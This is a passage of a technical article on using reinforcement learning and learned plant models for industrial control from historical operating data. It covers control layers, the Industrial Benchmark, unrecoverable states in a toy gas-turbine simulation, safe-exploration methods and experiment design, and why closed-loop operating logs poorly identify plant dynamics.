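# Learned plant models in place of exploration: reinforcement learning for industrial control from historical data

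## Background: control loops, reinforcement learning and a simulated plant

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program improves a controller by trial and error. It tries an action, receives a score for the result, and moves towards actions that scored well. A bad trial does no harm in a game or simulator, but on a gas turbine or a distillation column it can damage equipment or spoil the product. Since the 2000s, researchers have tried to avoid trials on the real plant, with much of the work done at the German engineering company Siemens. Engineers use the plant's operating log (the recorded measurements, actions and results of normal running) to fit a model that predicts how the plant responds, then search for a better controller using only that model.

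### The layers of control

A plant, in control engineering, is the physical system under control. It rarely has a single controller. At the bottom sit many small feedback loops, each of which holds one measured quantity at a target value, the setpoint. The usual kind is the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. Its output at time $t$, in the form that Gu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) give in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is

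$$u = K_p\,e + K_i \int_0^t e(s)\,ds + K_d\,\dot{e}$$

where the error $e$ is the setpoint minus the current value and $\dot{e}$ is its rate of change. The first term responds to the present error, the second to error that has built up, and the third to how fast the error is changing. An engineer tunes the three constants. (Many loops leave out the third term and go by the name PI.) Most controllers in the chemical industry are of this type, according to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), partly because they are easy to install and partly because most plants run near a steady state, where a linear approximation of their behaviour is good enough.

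A basic PID loop handles one measurement and one actuator, and it doesn't plan ahead. Model predictive control (MPC) can coordinate several measurements and actuators, and it does plan ahead. At each sampling instant, an MPC controller simulates the plant some steps into the future and finds the sequence of actions that best keeps the predicted plant near its setpoints and inside its limits. It applies only the first action, then repeats the calculation with fresh measurements. Vendors often sell MPC as "advanced process control", a label that also covers other additions to the basic loops. Himmel, Matschek and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes*, describe the control layers by time scale. An economic optimisation chooses setpoints for hours or days, MPC steers the plant towards them, and the PID layer carries out the decisions within seconds.

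Model predictive control already uses a plant model, usually derived from physical equations or from experiments on the plant. The learning approach instead builds its model from logs of normal operation. Its search also typically produces a finished control rule, which does not need a new optimisation at every step.

Human operators watch over all of this. They start and stop equipment, change setpoints and respond to alarms. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, puts the typical chance that an operator fails to take the correct action on demand at one in ten, or one in a hundred where the design is exceptionally careful.

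A separate layer of protection backs up the control loops and the operators. HSE distinguishes trips, which detect that the plant has left its safe limits and bring it back to a safe state, from interlocks, which block a control action that might start a hazard. Engineers often use "interlock" for both. HSE wants this layer to be independent enough of the control system that a single fault cannot disable both.

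For *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) built a simulated chemical plant with eight PI loops, 22 alarms for the operator and 11 interlocks. The reactor normally runs at about 336 K. If it reaches 348 K, an interlock cuts the heating and starts emergency cooling, overriding the loop and the operator. The interlock stays active until the temperature falls below 345 K and someone requests a reset. An interlock controls only the command sent to the equipment, so a damaged vent commanded to open fully will still let through only part of the flow.

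A turbine has a similar stack. *Introduction to Turbine Controls*, an Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) guide for turbines at nuclear plants, lists the basic duties as regulating speed, holding the set load, limiting how fast load rises, and protecting the turbine and generator. It includes an emergency trip system among the parts. A learned controller is usually added to such a stack and replaces little of it. For example, Siemens Energy's *GT Auto Tuner*, a commercial product for gas turbines, supplements the existing control system with a learned rule that continuously adjusts combustion. The interlocks stay in place, but they act at the limits of safe operation, and a controller can waste fuel or wear out burners for a long time without reaching those limits.

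### Reinforcement learning on a turbine

*Ensembles for Continuous Actions in Reinforcement Learning* (Duell and Udluft, 2013) describes a small gas turbine simulation that illustrates the basic terms. The turbine must deliver a required power output, the load, with low emissions and little humming. Humming comes from oscillations in the combustion, and strong oscillations fatigue the metal. Siemens' press text *Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes the resulting trade-off, in which lower emissions typically mean a shorter service life. The simulation has two adjustable settings. One, called pilot, trades humming against emissions. The other, called boost, reduces humming but adds thermal stress, which is penalized only after too much has accumulated.

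The *action* at each time step is the pair of changes to pilot and boost. The *reward* is a number that scores the result, here by penalising humming, emissions and excess temperature. Process engineers more often minimise a *cost*, which is a reward with the opposite sign. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) follows this convention.

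The *state* is everything about the present that bears on the future. A description of the plant is a *Markov state* if knowing more of the past would not improve the prediction. Instrument readings seldom provide such a complete description. In the turbine simulation, the emissions reading blends values from several past time steps, so the latest reading does not show the current emissions.

Since some consequences come late, the learner maximises a sum of rewards over time, the *discounted return*:

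$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward matters, so a later penalty for using boost has no weight. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a penalty ten steps after the next reward keeps about 35% of its weight, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ about 90%.

In reinforcement learning, a controller is called a *policy*, meaning a rule that turns measurements into actions. Bloor and colleagues stress that the goal is to find this rule rather than a good sequence of actions worked out in advance. A sequence would be of little use on a turbine, because gas quality and weather change from day to day.

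*Exploration* means taking an action to learn what it does, such as moving pilot to an untried level to see how emissions respond. *Online* learning alternates between acting on the plant and updating the policy, and it normally relies on exploration. *Offline* learning uses a fixed log, without new trials. The *behaviour policy* consists of the loops, operators or earlier controllers that chose the logged actions, and the log has no data on anything they never tried.

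The term *off-policy* is sometimes confused with *offline*. An off-policy algorithm can learn about one controller from data that another produced. Offline learning depends on that ability, but many off-policy algorithms still learn by acting. Gu and colleagues used three of them, and each training run took 35,000 steps of live interaction with a simulator, the first 10,000 of them random.

### Where the approach came from

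Siemens began applying neural networks to gas turbines in 1996, according to a company executive's account in Power Progress' *Utilizing reinforcement learning tools for real-time optimization of aging gas turbines*. By that account, the reinforcement learning methods of the time would have needed about 100 years of operating data from one turbine. The article doesn't show the calculation, so the figure is best read as an order of magnitude. Duell and Udluft also noted that running a turbine under an inferior policy is expensive, because it may force a load reduction or damage the hardware. They concluded that learning had to start from data of regular operation.

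The basic method appeared in 2007 in *The Recurrent Control Neural Network*, where Schaefer, Udluft and Zimmermann trained a network in two steps, both offline and on the same earlier observations. First, a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal memory from one time step to the next, learned to predict how the system responds to actions. They then froze that part and trained a second, smaller network to choose the actions that maximise the predicted reward. The European Patent Office's *Method for the Computer-Assisted Control and/or Regulation of a Technical System* (2012), a patent with a priority date of January 2007, covers the same two steps and names gas turbine control as an example.

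The 2007 test used the mountain car, a textbook exercise far removed from turbine control, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The learned controller needed 104 decisions, as few as the best hand-tuned solution. But the 100,000 training observations came from exploration in a simulator. Random actions never reached the top in the standard version of the task, so Schaefer and colleagues had to use another learning algorithm to collect useful data. The paper showed that the two-step search works when the data contain the information it needs, which an operating log may not.

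At the time the field called this *batch reinforcement learning*, because the learner receives its data in one batch. From about 2020 the wider field, which had grown well beyond industrial control, was called *offline reinforcement learning*. Two papers that use the same simulated plant show the change in their titles: *Batch Reinforcement Learning on the Industrial Benchmark* (2017) and *Learning Control Policies for Variable Objectives from Offline Data* (2023).

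### The Industrial Benchmark

That simulated plant matters because academic groups seldom get access to industrial systems or their data, and because many later results depend on it. Siemens researchers wrote it and published the code. *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems* (Hein, Depeweg and colleagues, 2017) describes the full design.

The controller has three "steerings", called velocity, gain and shift, each on a scale from 0 to 100. At each time step it proposes a change to each steering of at most 1 point for velocity, 10 for gain and 5.75 for shift, so moving velocity across its whole range takes at least 100 steps. A fourth quantity, $p$, acts on the plant from outside, like the demanded load of a power station or the wind on a wind turbine. The benchmark's name for $p$ is "setpoint", but "load" is clearer because $p$ is not a target for any control loop.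 The load can stay constant or drift up and down during a run.

Two outputs determine the reward, consumption $c$ and fatigue $f$:

$$r_{t+1} = -c_{t+1} - 3f_{t+1}$$

The earlier paper *Introduction to the "Industrial Benchmark"* (Hein, Hentschel and colleagues, 2016) gives the reward as minus consumption minus fatigue, with no factor of three. The reward is the same, because fatigue in that paper is on a scale three times larger.

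Consumption starts from an operational cost that depends on the load $p$, velocity $v$ and gain $g$:

$$\theta_t = \exp\left(\frac{2p_t + 4v_t + 2.5g_t}{100}\right)$$

This cost does not show up at once. What enters consumption is a weighted average of the values from five to nine steps earlier, with weights of 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9. Hein and colleagues modelled the lag on effects they had met in industry, such as heating during combustion. Fatigue has no such lag, and it moves the other way. Its basic value is

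$$f^b = \max\left(0, \frac{30000}{5v + 100} - 0.01g^2\right)$$

so that higher velocity or gain means less wear and more consumption.

An example shows why this is hard. Suppose load, velocity and gain are all at 50, and the controller raises gain by one full step, to 60. Basic fatigue drops immediately from about 61 to 50. Operational cost rises from about 70 to 90, but none of the increase appears in consumption for the next five readings. The first ninth of it then adds about 2 points, less than one standard deviation of the measurement noise at that level. Anyone judging the change by the readings directly after it would see a clear improvement.

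Whether the move raises reward depends on a factor the controller cannot observe. This factor is partly random and multiplies the basic fatigue by anything from one to three. It is driven by hidden variables that can grow uncontrollably past a threshold. With other effects held equal, the move lowers reward by about 9 points per step at the low end of the factor's range and raises it by about 13 at the high end.

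Shift influences a hidden cycle that raises or lowers consumption, and the best policy varies shift in a sine-like pattern around a point that depends on the load. Hein and colleagues chose this behaviour so that no fixed setting of the three steerings is optimal. That choice favours methods that learn a changing response over methods that find one good operating point and hold it, which may partly explain a learned controller's good results here.

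Each observation contains six values. A Markov state needs at least 20:

| Part of the state | Values | Observed? |
|---|---|---|
| Load, velocity, gain, shift, consumption, fatigue | 6 | Yes |
| Operational cost at each of the last nine steps | 9 | No |
| Position in the hidden cycle behind shift | 3 | No |
| Hidden variables behind fatigue | 2 | No |

The rules let the controller use all past observations and actions to estimate the rest. In principle, this history is enough to determine the nine past costs, since the formula for $\theta$ contains only quantities that the log records. The two fatigue variables depend on random draws, so no amount of history can determine them completely.

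The benchmark is detailed, but it does not model any real turbine. Hein and colleagues say they meant it to be as difficult as real industrial systems without approximating one. A good score is evidence that a method can cope with delay, noise and missing information, but it does not indicate how much nitrogen oxide a particular burner would emit. A further risk, according to the 2016 description, is that any gap between simulation and reality may push algorithm development in the wrong direction.

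The benchmark is still used, though not always in its original form. Gu and colleagues treated the setpoint as a target for velocity and replaced the reward with their own, so their scores cannot be compared with earlier ones.

Hein and colleagues propose two kinds of log for offline learning. The first comes from running a random behaviour policy for 1,000 steps at each of ten loads, which yields 10,000 transitions. The second comes from a safe but mediocre controller with limited randomness, and large parts of the state space never appear in it. They call the second more realistic, because engineers seldom run a fully random policy on a real plant.

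## What random actions do to a running plant, and what safer experiments look like

Engineers seldom let a random policy run on a real plant, partly because a plant can reach a state where failure is unavoidable while its readings still look good. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) precisely defines such states and demonstrates them in a toy gas turbine model.

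### States that are already lost

The definitions start from the *transition*, a single step from one state, through an action, to the next.

- A transition is *fatal* if its reward is below a safety threshold $\tau$, which stands for damage.
- A state is *supercritical* if no policy starting there can guarantee that a fatal transition never happens.
- A state is *critical* if it is not supercritical, but at least one available action may cause a fatal transition or lead to a supercritical state.
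- A state is *safe* if it is neither critical nor supercritical.
- A policy is *safe* if it takes only safe actions in safe states, and gets from any critical state back to a safe one in a finite number of steps without a fatal transition.

The toy turbine, called BurnSim, has two state variables: fuel $f$, between 0 and 1, and humming $h$. At each step the controller lowers fuel by 0.05, keeps it, or raises it by 0.05. Humming and reward then follow from the new fuel level:

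$$h_{t+1} = \max\left(2 f_{t+1} h_t,\ \frac{f_{t+1}}{5}\right)$$

$$r_t = 4 f_{t+1}^2 - \left(\frac{h_{t+1} - f_{t+1}/5}{5}\right)^2$$

The reward rises with fuel, because more fuel means more power, and falls with the square of the excess humming. The safety threshold is −1. Existing humming grows at every step when the fuel level is above 0.5 and dies down when it is below 0.5. Holding the turbine at 0.5 with the least possible humming gives a reward of exactly 1 per step. The optimal policy averages 1.166, so it has to run the turbine above 0.5 some of the time, where humming grows.

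Now take fuel at 0.8 and humming at 5. The reward in that state is 2.56 − 0.94 = 1.62, well above the optimal average. The controller has three possible moves:

| Move | Fuel and humming after it | Reward | Best reward available one step later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower fuel | 0.75 and 7.5 | 0.09 | −2.33 |
| Keep fuel | 0.80 and 8.0 | 0.10 | −3.37 |
| Raise fuel | 0.85 and 8.5 | 0.11 | −4.67 |

A fatal transition follows within two steps whatever the controller does. Raising fuel gives the best reward on the first step but the worst on the second, so a learner that considered only the next reward would choose it.

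The turbine becomes unrecoverable well before humming reaches 5. From fuel 0.8, the controller needs six cuts to reach 0.5, and humming grows 3.6-fold during those cuts. The turbine can therefore recover only if humming starts below about 2.0, but the reward at fuel 0.8 does not drop below −1 until humming reaches about 9.6. A controller that held fuel at 0.8 from the quietest possible start would cross the recovery limit on the sixth step, while still earning a reward of 2.3 per step. Its first fatal transition would come three steps later.

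At fuel 0.8 and humming 1.9, the turbine is in a critical state. It survives if the controller cuts fuel six times in a row, but is lost if the controller keeps or raises fuel even once before then. A policy that picks among these three moves at random would make all six cuts once in 729 attempts on average.

So a plant can be in danger without the current reward showing it. Exploring until the reward gets bad and then backing off would not protect this turbine. A safety trip triggered by the same reward would not protect it either, unless the trip could do something the controller can't, such as shutting off the fuel at once.

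### Runaway fatigue in the Industrial Benchmark

The controller can observe humming in BurnSim, but the corresponding variables in the Industrial Benchmark are hidden. One is tied to gain and the other to velocity, and both affect fatigue. Below 1.2, each variable shrinks by 10% per step while random shocks push it back up. Once it passes 1.2, it grows by 10% per step until it reaches a cap of 5, which takes about 15 steps. From the moment a variable passes 1.2, fatigue stays close to the highest level possible at the current velocity and gain.

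Hein and colleagues show a 200-step run with random actions in which the variable tied to gain starts to run away around step 90. By about step 100, fatigue has jumped to a higher, less noisy level, and from then on it has the largest effect on the reward.

The variable can be reset, but only at high gain. With the load at 50, the benchmark's equations give a necessary gain of about 87, where operational cost is around two and a half times what it is at a gain of 50. A random policy may trigger the reset by chance, but it does not search for it, and the learner cannot see the variable.

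### What trials cost on real plants

Most bad trials destroy nothing, but they still cost money. Process engineers know these costs from the experiments they already run on plants to build models for model predictive control (MPC). These experiments and the modeling account for most of the cost of installing MPC, according to Kuntz, Downs and colleagues (2023), in *An industrial case study on the combined identification and offset-free control*. In the common "open-loop" experiment, engineers switch off the relevant controllers and move the inputs themselves. Product quality is then difficult or impossible to hold, and the plant has to leave its best operating point to produce useful data. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Distillation Model-Predictive Control Projects*, an outline for a paper on four such projects, calls the tests "vexatious and expensive" and says they risk breaking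 process, equipment, safety and environmental limits.

A major drawback of experimenting on a running plant is the time it takes. *New Developments in Industrial MPC Identification* (Zhu, 2002) reports that a traditional test of a big refinery unit, such as one that distils crude oil, takes 15 to 20 days of round-the-clock work. Reinforcement learning from scratch tends to take longer. Gu and colleagues used 35,000 steps of live interaction for each training run. At one step every 30 seconds, that would take twelve days, with random actions for the first three and a half. On a unit that takes hours to settle, 30 seconds would be far too short to see what an action did.

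*Improvement of Identification Procedure Using Hybrid Cuckoo Search Algorithm* (2019) describes tests on the Chabahar gas power plant while it was connected to the main grid. Textbooks recommend test signals that switch rapidly and irregularly, because these reveal the most about the dynamics. The engineers ruled them out because sudden changes raised concerns about the plant's protection system, and instead used square pulses of about 5 MW in the power setpoint.

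Wear is harder to quantify, but large jumps in fan speed or valve position may degrade cooling hardware over time. Lazic, Lu and colleagues limited the size of each move for that reason in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018). *LC-Opt* (2025), which covers liquid cooling of supercomputers, describes comparing new control strategies on a live production machine as infeasible and too costly, and offers a simulator instead.

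In the United States, plants that hold large quantities of hazardous chemicals must also follow the federal process safety management standard. It requires their operators to write down operating limits and the consequences of going outside them, and to review the safety effects of a change in technology or procedures before making it. Unlike a learning algorithm that is free to choose any action, a test plan with fixed steps inside the written limits fits such a review fairly easily.

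Bloor and colleagues distinguish *statistical* safety, where a policy respects its limits on average, from *hard* safety, where it respects them at every time step. Process plants typically need hard safety both during and after learning, and the limits include temperatures, emission caps and product concentrations. Standard methods for constrained reinforcement learning mostly offer statistical safety, and only for the finished policy.

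### Why random actions also teach little

Random actions often teach the learner too little to justify these drawbacks. In the mountain-car test of 2007, random actions never got the car to the top, because getting there takes long runs of pushes in the right direction. Schaefer and colleagues also tried a simplified version in which the car took a new decision only every fifth time step. Each random action then lasted long enough to have an effect, and the random data were enough to train a controller that reached the top in 21 decisions, as few as the best hand-tuned solution.

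The Industrial Benchmark has a similar problem with velocity, which can change by at most 1 point per step. Uniformly random changes mostly cancel out. After 1,000 steps, velocity has typically drifted only about 18 points from its starting value of 50, so settings near 0 or 100 hardly ever appear in the log. Gain can change by up to 10 points per step, so the same log covers its range well.

Independent random moves also work poorly on high-purity distillation columns. The outputs of these columns are strongly correlated, so most input moves push them up or down together. A good controller also needs to know how the outputs change relative to each other, which is a much smaller effect. Zhu explains that the inputs have to move in a strongly correlated way for this effect to be visible in noisy data. Independent random moves rarely do this for long, but feedback from a running controller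 does it naturally.

Random test signals can still be useful. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) simulated a process under a PI controller and compared several test signals. A pseudo-random binary signal, which flips between two values at irregular intervals, gave a model essentially as good as the best from any signal tested. Without a test signal, the model improved very slowly, if at all. The pseudo-random signal also disturbed the process, and the paper is about how to balance model quality against that disturbance.

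### Designed tests

System identification, the branch of control engineering that builds models from measured data, has long dealt with this trade-off. Its main test in the process industries is the step test, in which an engineer moves one input, holds it while the plant responds, and then goes on to the next. Engineers use smaller pre-tests to choose the size and length of the steps. In an interview with McMillan and Weiner (2013), in *Model Predictive Control*, the control engineer Mark Darby advised testing near the expected limits as well as at the normal operating point, since a controller that pushes a plant towards its limits needs a model of how the plant behaves there.

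Zhu describes a faster alternative, in which software moves many inputs at once with irregular binary signals. It cuts the test of a crude-oil unit from 15–20 days to 5. (Zhu also worked for Tai-Ji Control, the company that sold this software.) He gives simple rules for adjusting such a test while it runs:

- Doubling the size of the moves halves the model error. So does running the test four times as long.
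- Doubling the average time between switches halves the error for slow responses and doubles it for fast ones.

By these rules, a plant that tolerates only half the disturbance needs a test four times as long. The rule about switching times also fits the mountain car, where longer actions revealed the slow response that mattered.

In a closed-loop test, the controllers stay on. Engineers add the test signal to the setpoints, and the controllers keep the plant near its targets and within its limits. Some plants can only be tested this way. The Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulated chemical plant, is unstable without its controllers, so *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) added a small pseudo-random signal to the purge gas setpoint and left the control loops running. The patent *Automated closed loop step testing of process units* describes a procedure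 that steps one variable at a time while the plant is within safe limits. If a variable leaves its limits, the procedure moves several variables together to bring the plant back.

Kuntz and colleagues built a model from data on setpoint changes at a working reactor in Eastman Chemical's plant in Kingsport, Tennessee. With this model, the mean of the objective that the MPC minimises was 38% lower than with the existing, hand-tuned model. This is good evidence that modest experiments on a real plant can improve control. But the process already had a working MPC, and Kuntz and colleagues note that a plant without any controller still needs open-loop tests first.

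*Adaptive experiment design for LTI systems* (2013) notes that a carefully designed experiment can take far less time than a step test or a purely random signal, but that the best design usually depends on the parameters the experiment is meant to find. The obvious solution is to start with a rough model and redesign the test as the model improves. The 2025 simulation of the PI-controlled process did this with a limit on how far the test may disturb the output. The disturbance could exceed the limit in the first few samples, because the model was still poor, but the method then quickly brought it under control. On a plant where exceeding the limit means damage, the risk is greatest in those first samples.

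Learning methods still make little use of this. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025), a review, calls input design especially critical for machine-learning models, which need a lot of data, and finds that the field has given it limited attention. The four distillation projects avoided step tests entirely by taking their models from physics-based simulations, which works where someone has already built a good simulation.

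### The safe exploration scheme of 2008

Hans and colleagues wanted a learner that could explore a plant on its own without ever causing a fatal transition. Their three-part scheme requires the plant to start in a safe state and at least one safe policy to exist.

The *backup policy* leads the plant back to familiar, safe territory whenever exploration reaches an unknown state. On an existing plant this can be the controller already in use, provided that it is safe. Otherwise the learner has to derive one from data. Ordinary reinforcement learning is unsuitable here, since it maximises the sum of rewards, and a good sum can hide one disastrous step. Hans and colleagues changed the target to the worst single reward still to come:

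$$Q^*_{\min}(s,a) = \min_{s'} \min\left[R^a_{s,s'},\ \max_{a'} Q^*_{\min}(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s'$ ranges over the possible next states and $R^a_{s,s'}$ is the reward for reaching $s'$. The backup policy picks the action with the highest value, which is the one whose worst outcome is least bad.

Before the learner tries an action, the *safety function* estimates the lowest reward that would follow if the learner took that action and then handed control to the backup policy. At fuel 0.8 and humming 5, for example, the current reward is 1.62, but if the controller lowers fuel and the backup policy keeps lowering it, the reward falls to about −11.8 on the way down. A correct safety function would return that lowest value, and so account for a danger that the current reward doesn't reflect. Engineers can rarely specify this function in advance, so the learner has to fit it to the data gathered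 so far and rely on it for actions it has not yet tried.

*Level-by-level exploration* keeps that extrapolation short. The starting state has level 0, and when the learner discovers a state by trying a new action, that state's level is one higher than the previous state's. The learner tries every action that looks safe at one level before moving to the next, so the explored area grows outward from states it has already visited.

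Hans and colleagues ran two experiments on BurnSim. One used a ready-made backup policy that raised fuel at or below 0.4 and lowered it otherwise. The other learned its backup policy from a safe teacher's demonstration of 324 transitions. Neither experiment caused a fatal transition, and both covered large parts of the area that can be explored safely. Because the demonstration was short, the learned backup policy was less safe than it could have been. As a result, the safety function rejected some harmless actions, and the explored area was smaller.

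Either data set was still good enough for a method called neural fitted Q-iteration to find a policy that averaged 1.166, equal to the optimum. A simpler method reached 1.164 with the first data set and 1.132 with the second.

BurnSim is an easy case, though, with only two variables, both fully visible, and no randomness. Hans and colleagues left open how the scheme would handle randomness and many variables, and how to estimate errors in the safety function. The last gap is serious because such errors could let a fatal action through.

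### Learning where the limits lie

Later work addresses that gap with models that estimate their own uncertainty. These are usually Gaussian processes, statistical models that return each prediction with an uncertainty band that widens away from the data. *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues, 2015) presents an active learning algorithm, one that chooses which measurement to take next, intended for uses such as engines and gas turbines. The algorithm uses one Gaussian process to separate safe settings from unsafe ones, then picks the measurement within the safe region that it expects to be most informative. The paper proves an upper bound on the probability of failure and tests the method on balancing an inverted pendulum.

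A test in 2025 used real hardware. Garg, Silvas and Willems (2025), in *Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control*, searched for the most efficient temperature setpoint in the thermal system of an electric vehicle, where one pressure had to stay below 21 bar. Their method tries settings whose results are uncertain, and takes smaller steps as the pressure nears its limit. They compared it in simulation with random exploration and with a method that always tries the most uncertain setting:

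| Method | Trials | Time | Kept within the pressure limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe exploration | 18 | 1.5 hours | Yes |
| Most uncertain setting | 22 | 1.83 hours | No |
| Random | 25 | 2.08 hours | No |

The safe method stopped at 23.7 °C, where its safety margin of 1 bar began. The best setting was 24 °C, and stopping 0.3 °C short reduced performance by about 0.1%. On a vehicle test bench, the method came within 2% of the best performance in two test cases without breaking the limit.

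These results are encouraging, but the task is easier than controlling a turbine because it had one setting to adjust and each trial lasted about five minutes so that the system could settle. The method also assumes that a trial has no effect on later ones. That assumption fails in BurnSim, where humming carries over from step to step and a setting that is harmless for one step is fatal after nine.

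*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues, 2026) addresses actions whose effects carry over to later steps. The method starts with a simple linear model of the plant and a controller that stabilises it, and uses a Gaussian process to learn what the linear model misses. At each step, it looks for an action close to the controller's choice that would still move the plant back towards its operating point even if the model were wrong by the full width of its uncertainty band. In a simulation of three connected water tanks, the method broke no limits, whereas exploration without the safety layer did.

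The guarantee depends on how reliably the band contains the true values. In the same paper's test on a small system, one popular family of Gaussian process models predicted well on average, but its 95% bands contained only about 34% of the true values. Another's contained 74.5%. Tonini and colleagues propose widening the bands until they pass a check on held-out data, but the check covers only the conditions in that data. Their method also relaxes the safety condition, at a penalty, when no available action can satisfy it, and the proof does not cover those moments.

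### Bounded random exploration in a live data centre

The best-known experiment of this kind on a large working plant used a much cruder rule. Lazic and colleagues, at Google, controlled the air on a server floor with many dozens of cooling units. Each unit had two controls, its fan speed and the opening of its water valve. Every 30 seconds, each control took a random step within fixed bounds:

$$u_{t+1} = \max\left(u_{\min},\ \min\left(u_{\max},\ u_t + \nu_t\right)\right), \qquad \nu_t \sim \text{Uniform}(-\Delta, \Delta)$$

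The range from $u_{\min}$ to $u_{\max}$ came from historical data, and $\Delta$ limited how fast a fan or valve could change. After three hours of experiments, Lazic and colleagues fitted a linear model to the results and used it for model predictive control.

This model and two others each ran the floor for about a day. The second had learned from a week of logs from the existing PID controllers, which is 56 times as much data. The third had learned from three hours in which the controller always took the action that looked best, without exploring. When temperatures and pressures were close to target, average cost was 110 for the model with deliberate exploration, 118 for the one trained on the week of logs and 140 for the one without exploration. Three hours of bounded random moves thus produced a better model than a week of normal operation, in which the PID controllers had held conditions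 too steady to show what each control does.

The new controller also had lower costs than the PID controllers, by 6% with the same kind of temperature target and by about 9% when it controlled the air temperature at the servers directly. It did worse when the servers were lightly loaded and the cooling water was cold. The tests lasted about a day each, under different weather and workloads, and Lazic and colleagues say a precise figure would need longer experiments. The ranking of the three models is probably more reliable than the exact savings, because the model trained on exploration data had the lowest costs in all four combinations of water temperature and server load that they compared.

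*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live experiments that Luo and colleagues published in 2022 on the cooling systems of two commercial buildings. Their controller filtered the candidate actions, then usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use but occasionally explored where its predictions were uncertain. The survey counts this as two field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that safety during exploration remains a challenge for reinforcement learning in data-centre cooling, and cites energy savings of 14–21% from offline learning in a production data centre.

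### What each method has to know in advance

All of these methods replace some exploration with prior knowledge, but they need different things before the first trial:

| Method | Needed before the first trial | Tried on |
|---|---|---|
| Step test | Suitable step sizes and settling times | Refineries and chemical plants |
| Closed-loop test (Kuntz and colleagues) | A working controller and the limits it enforces | Chemical reactor |
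| Scheme of 2008 (Hans and colleagues) | A safe starting state, a damage threshold, and a safe controller or teacher | Toy simulation |
| Safe setpoint search (Garg and colleagues) | A safe first setting, a stabilising controller, and a measurable quantity with a known limit | Simulation and vehicle test bench |
| Exploration around a linear model (Tonini and colleagues) | The linear model, a stabilising controller, all limits, and trustworthy uncertainty bands | Simulation |
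| Bounded random walk (Lazic and colleagues) | A safe range and a maximum rate of change for every control | Live data centre |

A plant that has run for years can supply most of this. It has a working controller, written limits, and a log showing a range of settings that caused no trouble. A new plant has much less, but Lazic and colleagues suggest starting with a narrow range of settings and widening it gradually.

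Fixed ranges suit a server floor, where conditions stay acceptable as long as every fan and valve stays within familiar settings. They suit BurnSim less well. Capping fuel at 0.5 would be safe, since humming could never grow, but no policy confined to that range can earn more than 1 per step, and the data would contain nothing about the higher fuel levels that the optimal policy needs. A range that included those levels would let a random walk stay there too long. To explore them safely, the learner needs a way to predict the consequences of its actions, such as a backup policy with a good safety function or a model of the plant.

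## What a plant's operating log contains and lacks

A plant that has run for years already has data for a learned model. Its *historian*, the database that stores the operating log, holds sensor readings, setpoints and the commands sent to valves and motors, but seldom a reward. As *NeoRL* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2021) points out, engineers calculate the reward afterwards from the recorded quantities, so they can reuse an old log for a new purpose.

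Operating logs usually contain enough readings, but they may record few responses to deliberate changes. A sensor that reports twice a second produces about 63 million values a year. If the process takes an hour to settle, fewer than 9,000 complete responses can occur in that time, and if operators change the setpoint once a week, only 52 of them follow a deliberate change. In Google's data centre, three hours of random control changes produced a better model than a week of logs from normal operation.

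### Why good control makes poor data

A good controller holds the plant near one operating point, so most rows of the log are nearly identical. The controller's actions are also a function of the measurements. If the valve opens by the same amount whenever the temperature is one degree low, the log has no example of a different response to the same situation.

*Data Quality Assessment for System Identification* (Shardt and Huang) defines *routine operating data* as data from a running control loop whose setpoint never changes. It describes such data as the most common kind in industry, but says engineers rarely build models from them because they can't tell whether the data are good enough. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) uses the term "Identifiability Trap" for the conflict that arises because stabilising a plant removes the variation a neural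 network needs to learn how the plant behaves. Lecture slides by Rivera quote the control theorist Lennart Ljung making a similar point in 1997, that feedback does the most where disturbances are strong and knowledge of the plant is poor, so the data are least informative there.

*A Synthetic Benchmark for Target-Centric Causal Discovery in Industrial Processes* (Ziletti, 2026) simulates a batch plant in which a controller holds a vessel's temperature by moving a coolant valve while colder raw material sometimes enters. As the control gets tighter, the slow part of the disturbance disappears from the temperature and shows up in the valve position. Temperature still affects product quality, but it varies too little for the effect to be easy to see. The cold raw material also still matters, but the data may show no link between it and quality.

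### Two models that fit the same log

A small example shows how badly this can go wrong. Let $y$ be the deviation of a temperature from its setpoint, and $u$ the deviation of the heating from its usual level. The real plant follows

$$y_{t+1} = 0.9y_t + 0.5u_t$$

so extra heat raises the temperature, as it should. The controller that produced the log used $u_t = -0.8y_t$. Substituting this gives $y_{t+1} = 0.9y_t - 0.4y_t = 0.5y_t$, and the log shows the deviation halving at every step.

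Now take a rival model:

$$y_{t+1} = 0.1y_t - 0.5u_t$$

In this model, extra heat lowers the temperature, which is physically absurd. But for the logged actions it gives $0.1y_t + 0.4y_t = 0.5y_t$, so it fits the log exactly as well as the true model.

The best controller for the rival model is $u_t = 0.2y_t$, which brings the predicted deviation to $0.1y_t - 0.1y_t = 0$ in one step. On the real plant, the same controller makes the next deviation $0.9y_t + 0.1y_t = y_t$, so the deviation never shrinks. If random disturbances keep arriving, their effects add up and the temperature wanders without limit.

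Pelckmans (2010), in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, gives the general form of this failure. For the plant above, every model

$$y_{t+1} = (0.9 - 0.8\gamma)\,y_t + (0.5 - \gamma)\,u_t$$

fits the log equally well, whatever the value of $\gamma$. Some of these models are worse than the rival:

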